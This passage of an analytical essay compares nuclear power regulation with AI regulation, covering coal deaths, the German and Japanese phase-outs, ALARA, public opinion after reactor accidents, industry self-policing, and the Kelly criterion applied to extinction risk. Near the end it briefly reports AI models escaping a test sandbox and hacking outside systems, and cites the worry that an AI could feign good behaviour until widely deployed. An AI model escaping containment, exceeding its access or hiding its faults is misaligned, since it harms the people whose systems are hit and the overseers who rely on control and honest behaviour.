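The 1.84 million figure estimates the deaths prevented by reactors that companies built, nearly all of them under some kind of safety regulation. People sometimes quote it as the harm done by regulation, but that harm would be the deaths from coal plants that ran because the rules had prevented a reactor, and nobody knows how many reactors the rules prevented.

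For a rough estimate, suppose that American safety rules alone kept utilities from finishing 50 of the 124 reactors that buyers cancelled, each with a capacity of 1,000 megawatts. Running at 60 percent of capacity, as American reactors did in the 1980s, they would have produced about 263 terawatt-hours a year. At 22 deaths per terawatt-hour, the coal plants that ran instead killed about 5,800 people a year, or 145,000 over 25 years. If the rules stopped only five reactors, the toll was a tenth of that.

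Weak demand for electricity undermines this estimate less than it might seem to. A finished reactor is cheap to run, so a utility with too many power plants would have run the reactor and burned less coal. The air would have been cleaner, though customers would still have paid for a plant they didn't need.

### Germany after Fukushima

The best evidence on what replaces nuclear power comes from countries that switched off working reactors. Germany closed eight of its seventeen soon after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and shut the last three in 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. They found that German coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost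 nuclear power. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution.

In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues had put the cost at about $12 billion a year and the extra deaths at 1,100 a year. Many readers learned of the death figure from Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), and people still quote it. The fall between the two versions shows how sensitive the result is to the modelling. The cost estimate also depends on the value economists put on a life, which in the working paper is about $7.6 million or a little more per death. And if Germany expanded wind and solar power faster because it was giving up reactors, some of the coal smoke would have been there even if the reactors had stayed open.

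Even at the low estimate of €3 billion a year, the German closures are hard to justify on safety grounds. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost 21.5 trillion yen, or about €175 billion. The closures would break even only if the ten or so reactors shut by 2017 would otherwise have had an accident that expensive every 58 years, or once per 580 reactor-years. The world has had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger to think the phase-out worthwhile.

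### Japan's cold winters

Japan lost its nuclear power more suddenly. By May 2012 all its reactors were offline, and apart from two that ran for about a year, none restarted until 2015. Power companies burned imported gas, oil and coal instead, and passed the cost on to their customers.

Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied how the higher prices affected people's health in a 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. Prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions and much less in others, depending partly on how much each had relied on nuclear power. The economists used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use, and to test whether more of them died in very cold weather. They calculated that higher prices led to at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the country's 21 largest cities. An earlier count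 had put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232, so they concluded that giving up nuclear power had killed more people than the accident did.

That comparison is a little shaky, because the official count of deaths linked to the evacuation later passed 2,300. But the 21 cities held only 28 percent of Japan's population. If people elsewhere reacted the same way, the national total was about 4,600, which again exceeds the evacuation toll. The estimate also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

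A more serious weakness is that other factors besides the reactor closures raised electricity prices. Imported gas was expensive in those years, and the yen fell sharply from late 2012. The government also urged people to save electricity, which could have led them to turn down the heating regardless of the price. Comparing regions helps the study account for factors that affected the whole country equally, but regions that had relied more on reactors also had to buy more of the expensive fuel.

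The fuels that replaced nuclear power did the damage in both countries, mainly through air pollution in Germany and through their price in Japan. But neither study measures the effect of the kind of rules that American utilities complained about. Germany's government closed reactors that its regulators had licensed, and Japan kept reactors shut while a new regulator wrote and applied stricter standards. Closing a working reactor also makes less economic sense than declining to build one, because the owner has already spent most of the money. The two studies are therefore strong evidence against panicky shutdowns but weaker evidence against careful licensing.

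### How much safety the rules produced

One defense of the rules is that they are why nuclear power's death rate is so low. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue this in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies. They write that the industry's safety record is "not due to the inherently low risk of ionizing radiation" but to the practices and regulations that governments are now loosening. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after managers had grown used to warning signs. That example shows that complacency can kill, but not how many accidents a particular reactor rule prevents.

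Engineers try to answer that with core-damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel will overheat and start to melt. They list the chains of failures that could lead to a meltdown, such as a stuck valve followed by a pump that doesn't start, estimate the probability of each step from equipment records, and add up the chains' probabilities. The first big study of this kind, the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, today's 94 American reactors would have one about every 210 years.

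The study had poor data on some equipment and overlooked causes such as ageing parts. Criticism led the NRC to back away from it in early 1979, just before the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident followed a sequence that the study had rated among the more likely ones, and engineers then used the study's method much more widely. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, calculated that average core-damage frequency at American plants fell by well over half between the early 1990s and 2005.

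Meltdowns are too rare to confirm such numbers. American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one serious meltdown, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 900 reactor-years to one per 200,000.

At least one rule seems to have made plants safer. In 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to keep their fuel cool for a time after losing both grid power and their emergency generators, as Fukushima later did. In 2003 NRC staff estimated that the rule had lowered core-damage frequency by about three in 100,000 per reactor-year. That reduction is worth $5.7 million a year for each reactor if a meltdown costs as much as Fukushima, roughly $190 billion, but only $30,000 if it costs as much as the cleanup at Three Mile Island, about $1 billion. The difference depends largely on whether the containment building holds, so a sturdy containment greatly improves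 safety and also makes each further rule against meltdowns less valuable.

### Reliability before and after the NRC changed course

Plant reliability gives some further evidence, because a well-maintained reactor breaks down less often and so needs its safety systems less often. In the 1980s American reactors ran at just over 60 percent of capacity, compared with 68 percent in France and Japan and 74 percent in Germany, according to Longstreth and colleagues. By 2000 some American plants were above 90 percent, and the American fleet is now the most reliable in the world.

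The NRC changed its methods twice during that time, so it is hard to say what the rules contributed. After Three Mile Island it stationed two inspectors at every plant and tightened operator training, and in 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. Operators complained that so many orders and reports distracted them from running their plants safely. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin reported that the NRC's official rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In the firm's survey, 41 percent of plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. Several utilities had paid for that study, but in 1995 the NRC's own inspector general found that inspectors had no clear idea of how to focus on what mattered most for safety.

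In 2000 the agency switched to a system that grades each problem by how much it affects safety. The industry liked it, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the industry's best-known critics. Reliability had already risen a long way under the earlier, stricter oversight, and it stayed high under the more selective system.

Plants also had a financial reason to improve. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned nothing when a plant stood idle. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that those reactors produced more electricity and became safer after the sale, compared with reactors that stayed with their old owners. The industry's own inspection body also pushed managers to do better. The safety rules therefore account for only part of the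 improvement. But the reactors Hausman studied had NRC inspectors on site the whole time, so her result doesn't show how the new owners would have behaved without them.

### What the worst accidents cost

Counting only deaths understates the harm from accidents. More than 150,000 people left their homes around Fukushima, some for good, and Soviet authorities eventually moved about 350,000 people away from land contaminated by Chernobyl. The Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, has estimated the cost of Fukushima at 35 to 81 trillion yen and thinks the government's figure is far too low. Belarus put its losses from Chernobyl at $235 billion over thirty years, and Ukraine and Russia had large losses too.

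If the two accidents together cost $700 billion, they come to at most $7 per megawatt-hour, since reactors have generated a little over 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1960s. Coal's 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour come to $187 per megawatt-hour at the $7.6 million per death that Jarvis and colleagues implied in 2019. The figure for American coal in 2020, which was fairly clean, is about $16, so nuclear power did less damage per megawatt-hour than even that coal, with the worst accidents included.

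All of these reactors had regulators of some kind, however, and the Soviet regulators were weak. A world with no nuclear regulation might have had many more than two accidents. Japan's experience also suggests that a bad accident can lead a country to shut down its safe reactors along with the damaged ones. By preventing accidents, safety rules can also prevent such shutdowns and the deaths that follow from them, a benefit that studies of radiation deaths leave out.

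### The dispute over LNT and ALARA

The argument about excessive caution is sharpest over very small radiation doses. Critics say that LNT, the assumption that no dose is entirely safe, and ALARA, the rule based on it, make companies spend money on health gains that nobody can measure. President Trump's 2025 order on the NRC said both "lack sound scientific basis", the American Institute of Physics reported. The order also said that they made plants protect people from doses smaller than those they already get from nature. Scientists at the Idaho National Laboratory argued the same year that the NRC could drop ALARA and raise the dose limit for workers without harming anyone's health.

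Guerra and Khlaaf think the critics misread both. They accept that evidence of harm is weak or inconclusive at doses below 100 millisieverts, about 30 times what an American receives from nature in a year. But they point out that some studies find a higher risk at low doses than LNT predicts, and that the critics cite only those finding a lower risk or none. The rival models, in which small doses are harmless or even beneficial, lack solid human data, and the main international scientific bodies still recommend LNT.

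Guerra and Khlaaf also say that ALARA has never meant reducing doses regardless of cost. It requires an operator to weigh the benefit of each further reduction against its cost, and to stop when the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. If some plants or inspectors apply the principle badly, Guerra and Khlaaf would correct how it is applied without abandoning it. They add that critics blame ALARA for delays that have many other causes, which fits the construction record.

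In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC sides partly with each camp. It agrees with the defenders on the science, keeping the linear model as the best available and saying that scientists have not established any safe threshold. It cites a 2020 analysis that concluded a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of a worker's legal annual limit.

The agency agrees with the critics about how ALARA has been applied. It says plants and inspectors have often pursued lower doses "without a reasonable stopping point", and that ALARA may harm society more than the radiation it prevents would, because it discourages the use of nuclear power. In 2021 the agency denied petitions against LNT and ALARA, and defended ALARA as a requirement to take reasonable measures. It now says that description was correct but that people haven't applied ALARA that way.

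The prices explain a lot of the disagreement. The NRC's proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem avoided as an example of a reasonable cost, according to AIP. The agency multiplied about $9 million, roughly the value American officials usually assign to a life, by the risk of death that LNT implies for one rem. So a plant that stops at $5,200 spends about as much to save a life as other regulated industries do. But the NRC says that most plants set their own figure well above this. A plant that spends $50,000 per person-rem is paying almost $90 million for each death it prevents, which is a poor use of money even if LNT is exactly right.

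The critics can therefore be right about wasteful spending even if they are wrong about the biology. ALARA's current cost may also be modest. The NRC expects its proposal to save industry $9.5 million a year, which would be only about $100,000 per reactor even if reactors got all of it.

The change was still only a proposal as of late August 2026, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026). McDermott reported in July that the NRC expected to finish the rule in the coming months. The agency would replace ALARA with specific protective steps, required as a worker's dose rises towards the limit. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA from its own rules in January without a direct replacement, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, wants to keep ALARA at existing plants and drop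 it only for new ones.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, objects that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission confirms the science behind ALARA and then removes the protection that follows from it. The commission answers that it is not weakening safety standards. Its proposal would keep the general dose limits, but it would do more than clarify a vague rule. It would let some workers exceed an annual limit as long as their total over several years stayed low enough, and it would let companies apply for higher public limits case by case.

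### Too strict, or wrong to regulate at all

The excess premise can mean that the last and most expensive American requirements did more harm than good. This is probably true of the decades when coal was the main alternative. If the rules stopped 50 reactors, they would have had to prevent about one accident per decade, each as deadly as the highest estimates for Chernobyl, to save as many people as the coal smoke killed. Nothing in the record of Western reactors suggests a danger that large. The case is weaker if the rules stopped only a handful of reactors. It is also weaker for recent years, when a new reactor would mostly have replaced gas or cleaner coal.

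Not every rule was too strict, either. The 1988 requirement on power failures probably improved safety enough to justify its cost, and strong containment buildings almost certainly did. The critics' case is strongest against requirements that kept growing with no agreed stopping point, such as ALARA as many plants practised it, and against inspectors' demands that went beyond the written rules.

The evidence does not support another reading of the premise, that governments should have left nuclear power unregulated. The low death rates come from an industry that was regulated nearly everywhere, so they can't show how many people an unregulated one would have killed. Even the current American reforms keep licences, inspectors and dose limits.

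Some of the blame belongs to lax rules for coal. The NRC's job was to make reactors safe, not to consider the air pollution that would result if a utility gave up on a reactor and kept an old coal plant running. Trump's order criticised the agency for ignoring that other energy sources "also carry risk". But Congress had also exempted existing coal plants from the strict pollution standards it set for new ones in 1970. Most of the deaths attributed to nuclear caution were caused by coal pollution that the government could have made plant owners clean up decades earlier, with or without new reactors.

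## Reactor accidents, public trust and the case for early rules

Some people who want AI safety rules agree that nuclear power stalled and that the world is worse off for it, but they blame the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. In their account, the accidents made the public distrust the industry, and frightened voters then won harsh rules or closures. They conclude that an AI industry that wants to keep growing should accept modest rules early, before an accident makes severe ones popular.

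### What happened at the three plants

On 28 March 1979, a pump supplying cooling water to Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. According to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a relief valve opened as the pressure rose. The valve stuck open, and the reactor lost water. The NRC says the operators had no clear signal that the valve was open, so they misread the alarms and reduced the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted.

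The containment building at Three Mile Island held nearly all of the radioactive material. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. Even under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, that would eventually cause only about one cancer death. But for several days nobody outside the plant knew how bad the accident was, and well over 100,000 people left their homes. The NRC then rewrote its requirements for operator training and emergency planning and tightened its oversight, according to its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

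On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Operators had switched off safety systems, and the reactor's design allowed its power to surge out of control. It had no Western-style containment building. Ortwin Renn, in *Public responses to Chernobyl*, counts 31 immediate deaths and 130,000 people evacuated. Estimates of the eventual death toll run from a few hundred to about 60,000. European governments restricted the sale of milk and vegetables, but their limits differed so much that milk on sale in France would have been illegal in Germany. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its plants.

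In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami killed about 20,000 people in Japan. The tsunami flooded the emergency generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. An opinion column in the Washington Examiner claims that radiation killed nobody, though Japan's government has attributed one worker's death to it. The evacuation killed far more people than radiation did. Japan took all its reactors offline, and Germany decided to give up nuclear power by 2022.

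### Opinion before and after

Pollsters had been asking about nuclear power for years, so it is possible to compare opinion before and after the first two accidents.

| Accident and country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States | Supporters of new plants ahead by 26 points | Ahead by 1 point within weeks, by 12 in January 1980 |
| Chernobyl, West Germany | 52% for the nuclear programme, 46% against (1982) | 29% for, 69% against |
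| Chernobyl, Britain | 34% for expansion, 53% for no new plants or for closures (March 1986) | 18% and 75% (May 1986) |
| Chernobyl, United States | 44% opposed | 49% opposed |

The first row comes from Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls. The other rows come from Renn. The German comparison is the weakest because four years separate the 1982 poll from the accident.

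Three Mile Island did less lasting damage to public support for nuclear power than people often assume. Supporters regained about half of their lost lead over opponents within nine months, and the share of Americans who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only two points. Opinion had also begun to turn against nuclear power before the accident. In October 1978 a Harris poll found, for the first time, a clear majority against having a nuclear plant in their own community, by 56 percent to 35, and those figures hardly changed after the accident.

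Chernobyl's effect lasted longer. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* surveyed the same Dutch people four times, starting two months before the accident. It found that their hostility to nuclear energy grew, eased after half a year, and was highest at the end of 1987. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Rosa (2001) describes a US public that became ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after Chernobyl.

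American polls differ on the timing, however. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports that 62 percent opposed new plants after Chernobyl, and describes this as the first majority against them. Other polling put opposition at nearly two-thirds by 1984, two years before Chernobyl. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Bisconti, 2021) argues that support for new plants did not fall until three years after Three Mile Island, when the energy crisis had passed and people no longer saw a need for them. Bisconti has long polled for the nuclear industry, but the explanation fits the fall in electricity demand.

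After Fukushima, 38 percent of Americans said the accident made them less likely to support new plants, and 57 percent said it made no difference. Trust can also recover. Gallup (2019) found Americans split 49 to 49 on nuclear energy, and Bisconti Research (2026) found 77 percent in favour. The two firms' results aren't directly comparable, so the 28-point gap between them doesn't measure the change in support.

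### The Kemeny Commission and INPO

President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member panel, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. The panel blamed human problems more than faulty equipment, according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. Jack Devanney's *TMI Lessons* quotes the panel's finding that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was "unable to fulfill its responsibility for providing an acceptable level of safety". The panel also warned that the agency tended to equate following regulations with being safe, and that a large and complex enough body of rules could make plants less safe.

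The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chairman more power. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader said the industry was relieved that the report didn't call for a moratorium on new plants.

City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, cites the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* in support of abolishing the NRC, and says the commissioners wanted smarter rules, not more of them. That is only half of what they recommended, because they also asked for a new agency that would set strict standards. The report adds that obeying those standards would not guarantee safety, so the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence".

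The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to do that. Its inspectors, some of them on loan from other companies' plants, watch a plant's staff at work, grade the plant and tell its managers what to fix. Every American utility with a reactor belongs to INPO. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

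INPO also seems to have saved its members money. Camacho cites 1998 research that linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns, each of which costs about $10 million to recover from. INPO was probably only one of several causes of the improvement.

### Why one company's accident harms the others

Most people can't tell a careful reactor operator from a careless one, so an accident at one plant makes them distrust all plants. Making one plant safer therefore protects every company's business, but the company that runs the plant pays the whole cost. Suppose ten equal companies would together lose $50 billion after a bad accident, and one of them could spend $1 billion to make that accident five percentage points less likely. This would save the industry $2.5 billion in expected losses, but the company's own share would be only $250 million, so it would not spend the $1 billion.

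After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear executives called themselves "hostages of each other". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging facts about both began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

Peer inspection lets companies find a careless member before it has an accident, and shared insurance gives them a financial reason to act. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A company must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and a bad inspection can raise its premium. If a plant has an accident, the other owners help pay for it through NEIL.

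In 1979, an ordinary commercial insurer already covered plant owners' liability to the public. Congress had also required all reactor operators to help pay for a very large accident, but only after it happened. Neither arrangement led them to police one another. Trout thinks this shows the advantage of a mutual whose members pay premiums in advance. It may also show that companies don't organise until an accident has frightened them, which would make AI companies less likely to organise before one.

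Trout's paper, published in December 2025, applies this history to frontier AI. One developer's carelessness could discredit the whole industry and start an "AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest. Good intentions wouldn't prevent this. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a model is about 40 percent.

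Trout proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised mutual owned by the developers. The mutual would inspect its members and could pay for safety research that no single company would fund. Developers would not be allowed to insure themselves through subsidiaries. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which has a commercial interest in the idea but did not fund the research behind the proposal.

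This could be harder for AI than it was for reactors. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and Trout estimates that commercial insurance could cover at most about $20 billion. AI developers also compete for the same customers and guard their methods, whereas most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and lost little by showing one another how they operated.

Even the nuclear arrangement is struggling to attract new companies. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's programme for test reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. A start-up with no running reactors has little to lose if the industry's reputation is bad, and it has no experience of INPO's benefits.

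### Warnings of an "AI Chernobyl"

The most direct case for early AI rules on these grounds is *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It warns that one large disaster, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon, could turn Americans against the technology and let China take the lead. It asks the government to keep its AI safety experts, test the most advanced models, collect incident reports and plan with companies for emergencies. These measures are light, and the full essay, published by Just Security, expresses as much concern about "heavy-handed regulations" as anyone who uses the nuclear analogy.

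*PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* argues that supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) should back safety measures now, because a disaster could bring a slowdown lasting decades. By the same reasoning, people who want to halt the development of advanced AI, as PauseAI does, should worry that safety work will prevent the small disasters that would alarm the public, but leave the largest danger in place.

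The author partly disowns this, telling readers to note the date of posting and warning them against clever schemes. The problem is still real. If only an accident can produce strong rules, early light rules may protect the industry better than they protect the public.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 Live Science opinion article, Akhil Bhardwaj says that AI companies, too, are now hostages of one another. If one releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards, others may take it as permission to do the same. Bhardwaj still considers government regulation essential, but asks whether the companies can regulate themselves before they lose their credibility, and offers the nuclear industry as the blueprint.

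### How well the nuclear record supports the reply

Three Mile Island can't have ended the American reactor boom, because orders had collapsed four years earlier. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. According to the Just Security essay, the accident was associated with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and countries were over 90 percent less likely to build after Chernobyl. These figures are easy to misread as the effect of the accidents alone, but slower growth in electricity demand and rising costs would have reduced construction in those years anyway.

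Poberejsky and Gex (2024) go further in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. They blame the Three Mile Island accident for halting the growth of the American reactor fleet, and estimate that nuclear power could otherwise have prevented 2.3 million early deaths. But they start from the same inflated figure of 1,000 plants that Andreessen uses.

The evidence that accidents set back nuclear power is stronger abroad. Italy, Germany and Japan closed or idled working reactors soon after an accident, and demand or construction costs don't easily explain those decisions.

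Defenders of the nuclear analogy also answer that Three Mile Island hurt almost nobody, so the damage came from the reaction to it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, blames "hyperbolic media meltdowns" and a fearmongering campaign that it says effectively killed nuclear energy in the United States. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly supports this view. Television networks gave the accident 40 percent of their evening news in the first week, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. But the post also blames the plant's owner, whose spokesmen made reassuring statements and then had to retract them.

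An industry can't count on a calm public, though, and if a harmless accident can cost it billions, it has even more reason to prevent one. The reply is also more compatible with the analogy than it seems, because new rules accounted for much of the accident's cost to the industry. Someone can believe both that accidents turned the public against reactors and that the resulting regulation was excessive.

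Nuclear power already had early rules, which is the harder problem for the reply. Three Mile Island's operators worked under federal licences at a plant that had passed two rounds of review, and the Kemeny Commission thought the number of regulations was part of the trouble. The accident supports rules that make operators notice and report small failures much more than it supports the idea that any early rule protects an industry.

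National rules also can't prevent accidents in other countries, and Chernobyl helped turn Americans against new plants. Strict American standards may still have limited the damage to public support. Within a week of the accident, the American industry was advertising that its reactors had containment buildings, and Bisconti found that 66 percent of Americans had heard about differences between Soviet and American plants. An American AI company could make a similar case after an accident in China only if its safeguards were better and people could check them.

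### AI incidents and the reaction in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked into outside systems. CNAS called it a warning shot and the first publicly known case of its kind. Bhardwaj mentions another case, in which a rogue AI hacked an Australian government healthcare website.

Americans were worried about AI by the autumn. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 percent in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. Fortune reported concern about AI's pace in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters want a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)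 found that people wanted to slow development, not stop it.

High support for regulation doesn't by itself show that the incidents changed anyone's mind. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best comparison over time. In October, 66 percent of respondents wanted more regulation, six points more than in December 2025. By comparison, the lead of supporters of new reactors over opponents fell by 25 points within weeks of Three Mile Island, though the poll questions were different. People also had other reasons to turn against AI in 2026, including jobs and electricity bills, so the incidents may explain only part of this small increase.

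The industry reacted more visibly than the public. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which drew more than 1,300 signatures (Scott, 2026, *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*). In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities and cited recent cyberattacks by AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by demanding a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Conley, 2026, *‘Hit the Brakes’*), but Congress has passed neither.

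The incidents did not scare off investors. Alberto Toscano notes in *The Superintelligence Racket* (2026) that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of about $2 trillion, in the largest public offering ever. So far there has been no backlash of the kind the reply predicts. But the incidents caused no identifiable deaths and led to no live television coverage of a frightened town, so they are a poor guide to how people would react to an AI disaster that killed thousands.

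The federal government's main response was a voluntary accord, which President Trump announced on 29 September. In it, AI companies promised strong internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no effective enforcement. Matt Stoller, a critic of corporate monopolies, had argued two weeks earlier in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) that letting AI companies decide how they are governed is the more immediate danger.

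INPO also began as self-policing, but it could turn to the NRC. It once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the agency, which could have revoked the company's licence. AI companies don't need a federal licence, so their accord carries no such threat.

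## Whether AI risk resembles reactor risk

The best-known attack on the premise that AI risk resembles reactor risk is *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, the blogger Scott Alexander's March 2023 reply to Aaronson's post. Alexander agreed with Aaronson that the antinuclear movement did great harm, and added that ethics boards for medical research and planning rules for housing had done similar damage. But he rejected extending the argument to AI, because a society can survive a failed reactor but not a failure that kills everyone.

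Alexander answered, in part, that people may judge a technology by what it is, as well as by how earlier technologies turned out. If Osama bin Laden opened a laboratory to make a supervirus, nobody would have to let him continue just because past fears of progress were exaggerated. Alexander also thought AI could fail in an unusual way. A faulty aeroplane crashes visibly, but a faulty AI might pretend to work well until millions of copies were in use. He admitted that the opponents of every technology have some story about why it is special, so he put more weight on an argument about gambling.

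### The Kelly criterion

The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, tells a gambler what share of their money to stake on a favourable bet that they can repeat. The formula is

f = p − q/b

where f is the share to stake, p is the chance of winning, q is the chance of losing, and b is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins. Suppose a coin lands the gambler's way 60 percent of the time and the bet pays even odds, so that b is 1. Then f = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the gambler should stake 20 percent of whatever they have on each toss.

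Staking everything looks better on average, since each toss turns a dollar into an expected $1.20 and ten tosses turn it into about $6.19. But that average comes entirely from the roughly one gambler in 165 who wins all ten tosses and leaves with $1,024, while the others lose everything.

A gambler who stakes 20 percent of their money each time and has ordinary luck, six wins and four losses, turns a dollar into $1.22. With the same luck, a gambler who stakes 60 percent each time ends up with 43 cents. So a gambler can lose money on a good bet by staking too much.

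Alexander gave the example of a gambler who guesses a coin flip correctly 75 percent of the time and, under the formula, should stake half his money. He concluded more broadly that nobody should bet everything at once, even on a very good bet, which he thinks technology is. Leaded petrol and thalidomide were losing bets, but society mostly recovered from them. Building reactors at full speed might have led to one or two more Chernobyls, and he thinks that would have been well worth it. If Chernobyl eventually kills 60,000 people, that will be about one for every 130,000 now alive, whereas an AI that could kill everyone would put the whole population at stake.

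He ended by imagining ten technologies, each with a 50–50 chance of going well or badly. If all ten are like nuclear power, a few people probably die in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. If all ten are like AI, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone dies.

Whether AI risk resembles reactor risk depends on which AI danger a rule is meant to prevent. If a chatbot spreads false rumours or a hiring program discriminates, the damage is limited and people can correct it, so the comparison with reactors is reasonable. Alexander thought Aaronson was mainly answering people who wanted to ban AI over harms like these. Aaronson wrote that if you believe AI is likely to wipe out humanity, "then nothing else is relevant".

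The size of a reactor accident has a physical limit, because a reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material and the wind can carry only so much of it to where people live. The activists of the 1970s who thought they were preventing a catastrophe could have known this, so their mistake doesn't necessarily count against people who now warn of a catastrophe from AI. The activists had a better case when they worried that power reactors would help more countries build nuclear weapons, since a nuclear war could kill billions.

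### Objections to the Kelly argument

The formula maximises the average logarithm of the gambler's wealth, which treats every doubling as equally valuable and losing everything as infinitely bad. Someone who valued each extra dollar as much as the last should stake everything every time and accept almost certain ruin. Kelly's rule can also be defended without the logarithm, because over enough bets a gambler who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes some other share. But that defence needs a long series of bets, and humanity may face the AI gamble only once.

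The infinite loss also makes the rule too strict. The formula never gives a stake of 100 percent, however large the prize, if there is any chance of losing. Read literally, it forbids any technology with the slightest chance of killing everyone. Alexander doesn't read it that way, since he says the first vaccination had some minute chance of creating a germ that killed everyone but doesn't think people should have refused to try it.

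In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) instead treats extinction as a very large but finite loss. He counts being dead as zero wellbeing, so extinction destroys only the wellbeing that people would otherwise have had. In one version of his model, AI raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent but carries a one-time risk of extinction when people first use it. He asks how large that risk could be before people would be better off without AI.

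In Jones's model, the extinction risk worth accepting depends mostly on how fast extra wealth stops making people better off. If each doubling of income adds about as much wellbeing as the last, a chance of extinction up to 35 percent is worth taking. If the benefits of wealth level off towards a ceiling, which economists usually consider more realistic, the limit falls to 4.9 percent, or to 1.9 percent if they level off faster. The first case assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth. The same assumption makes a gambler following Kelly's rule careful, but it leads Jones's society to accept a high risk because extinction is a finite loss in his model and the possible gain is unlimited.

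If the wellbeing that money can bring has a ceiling, even infinite wealth adds little. In the 4.9 percent case, the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum, so an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify only a 7.1 percent risk of extinction.

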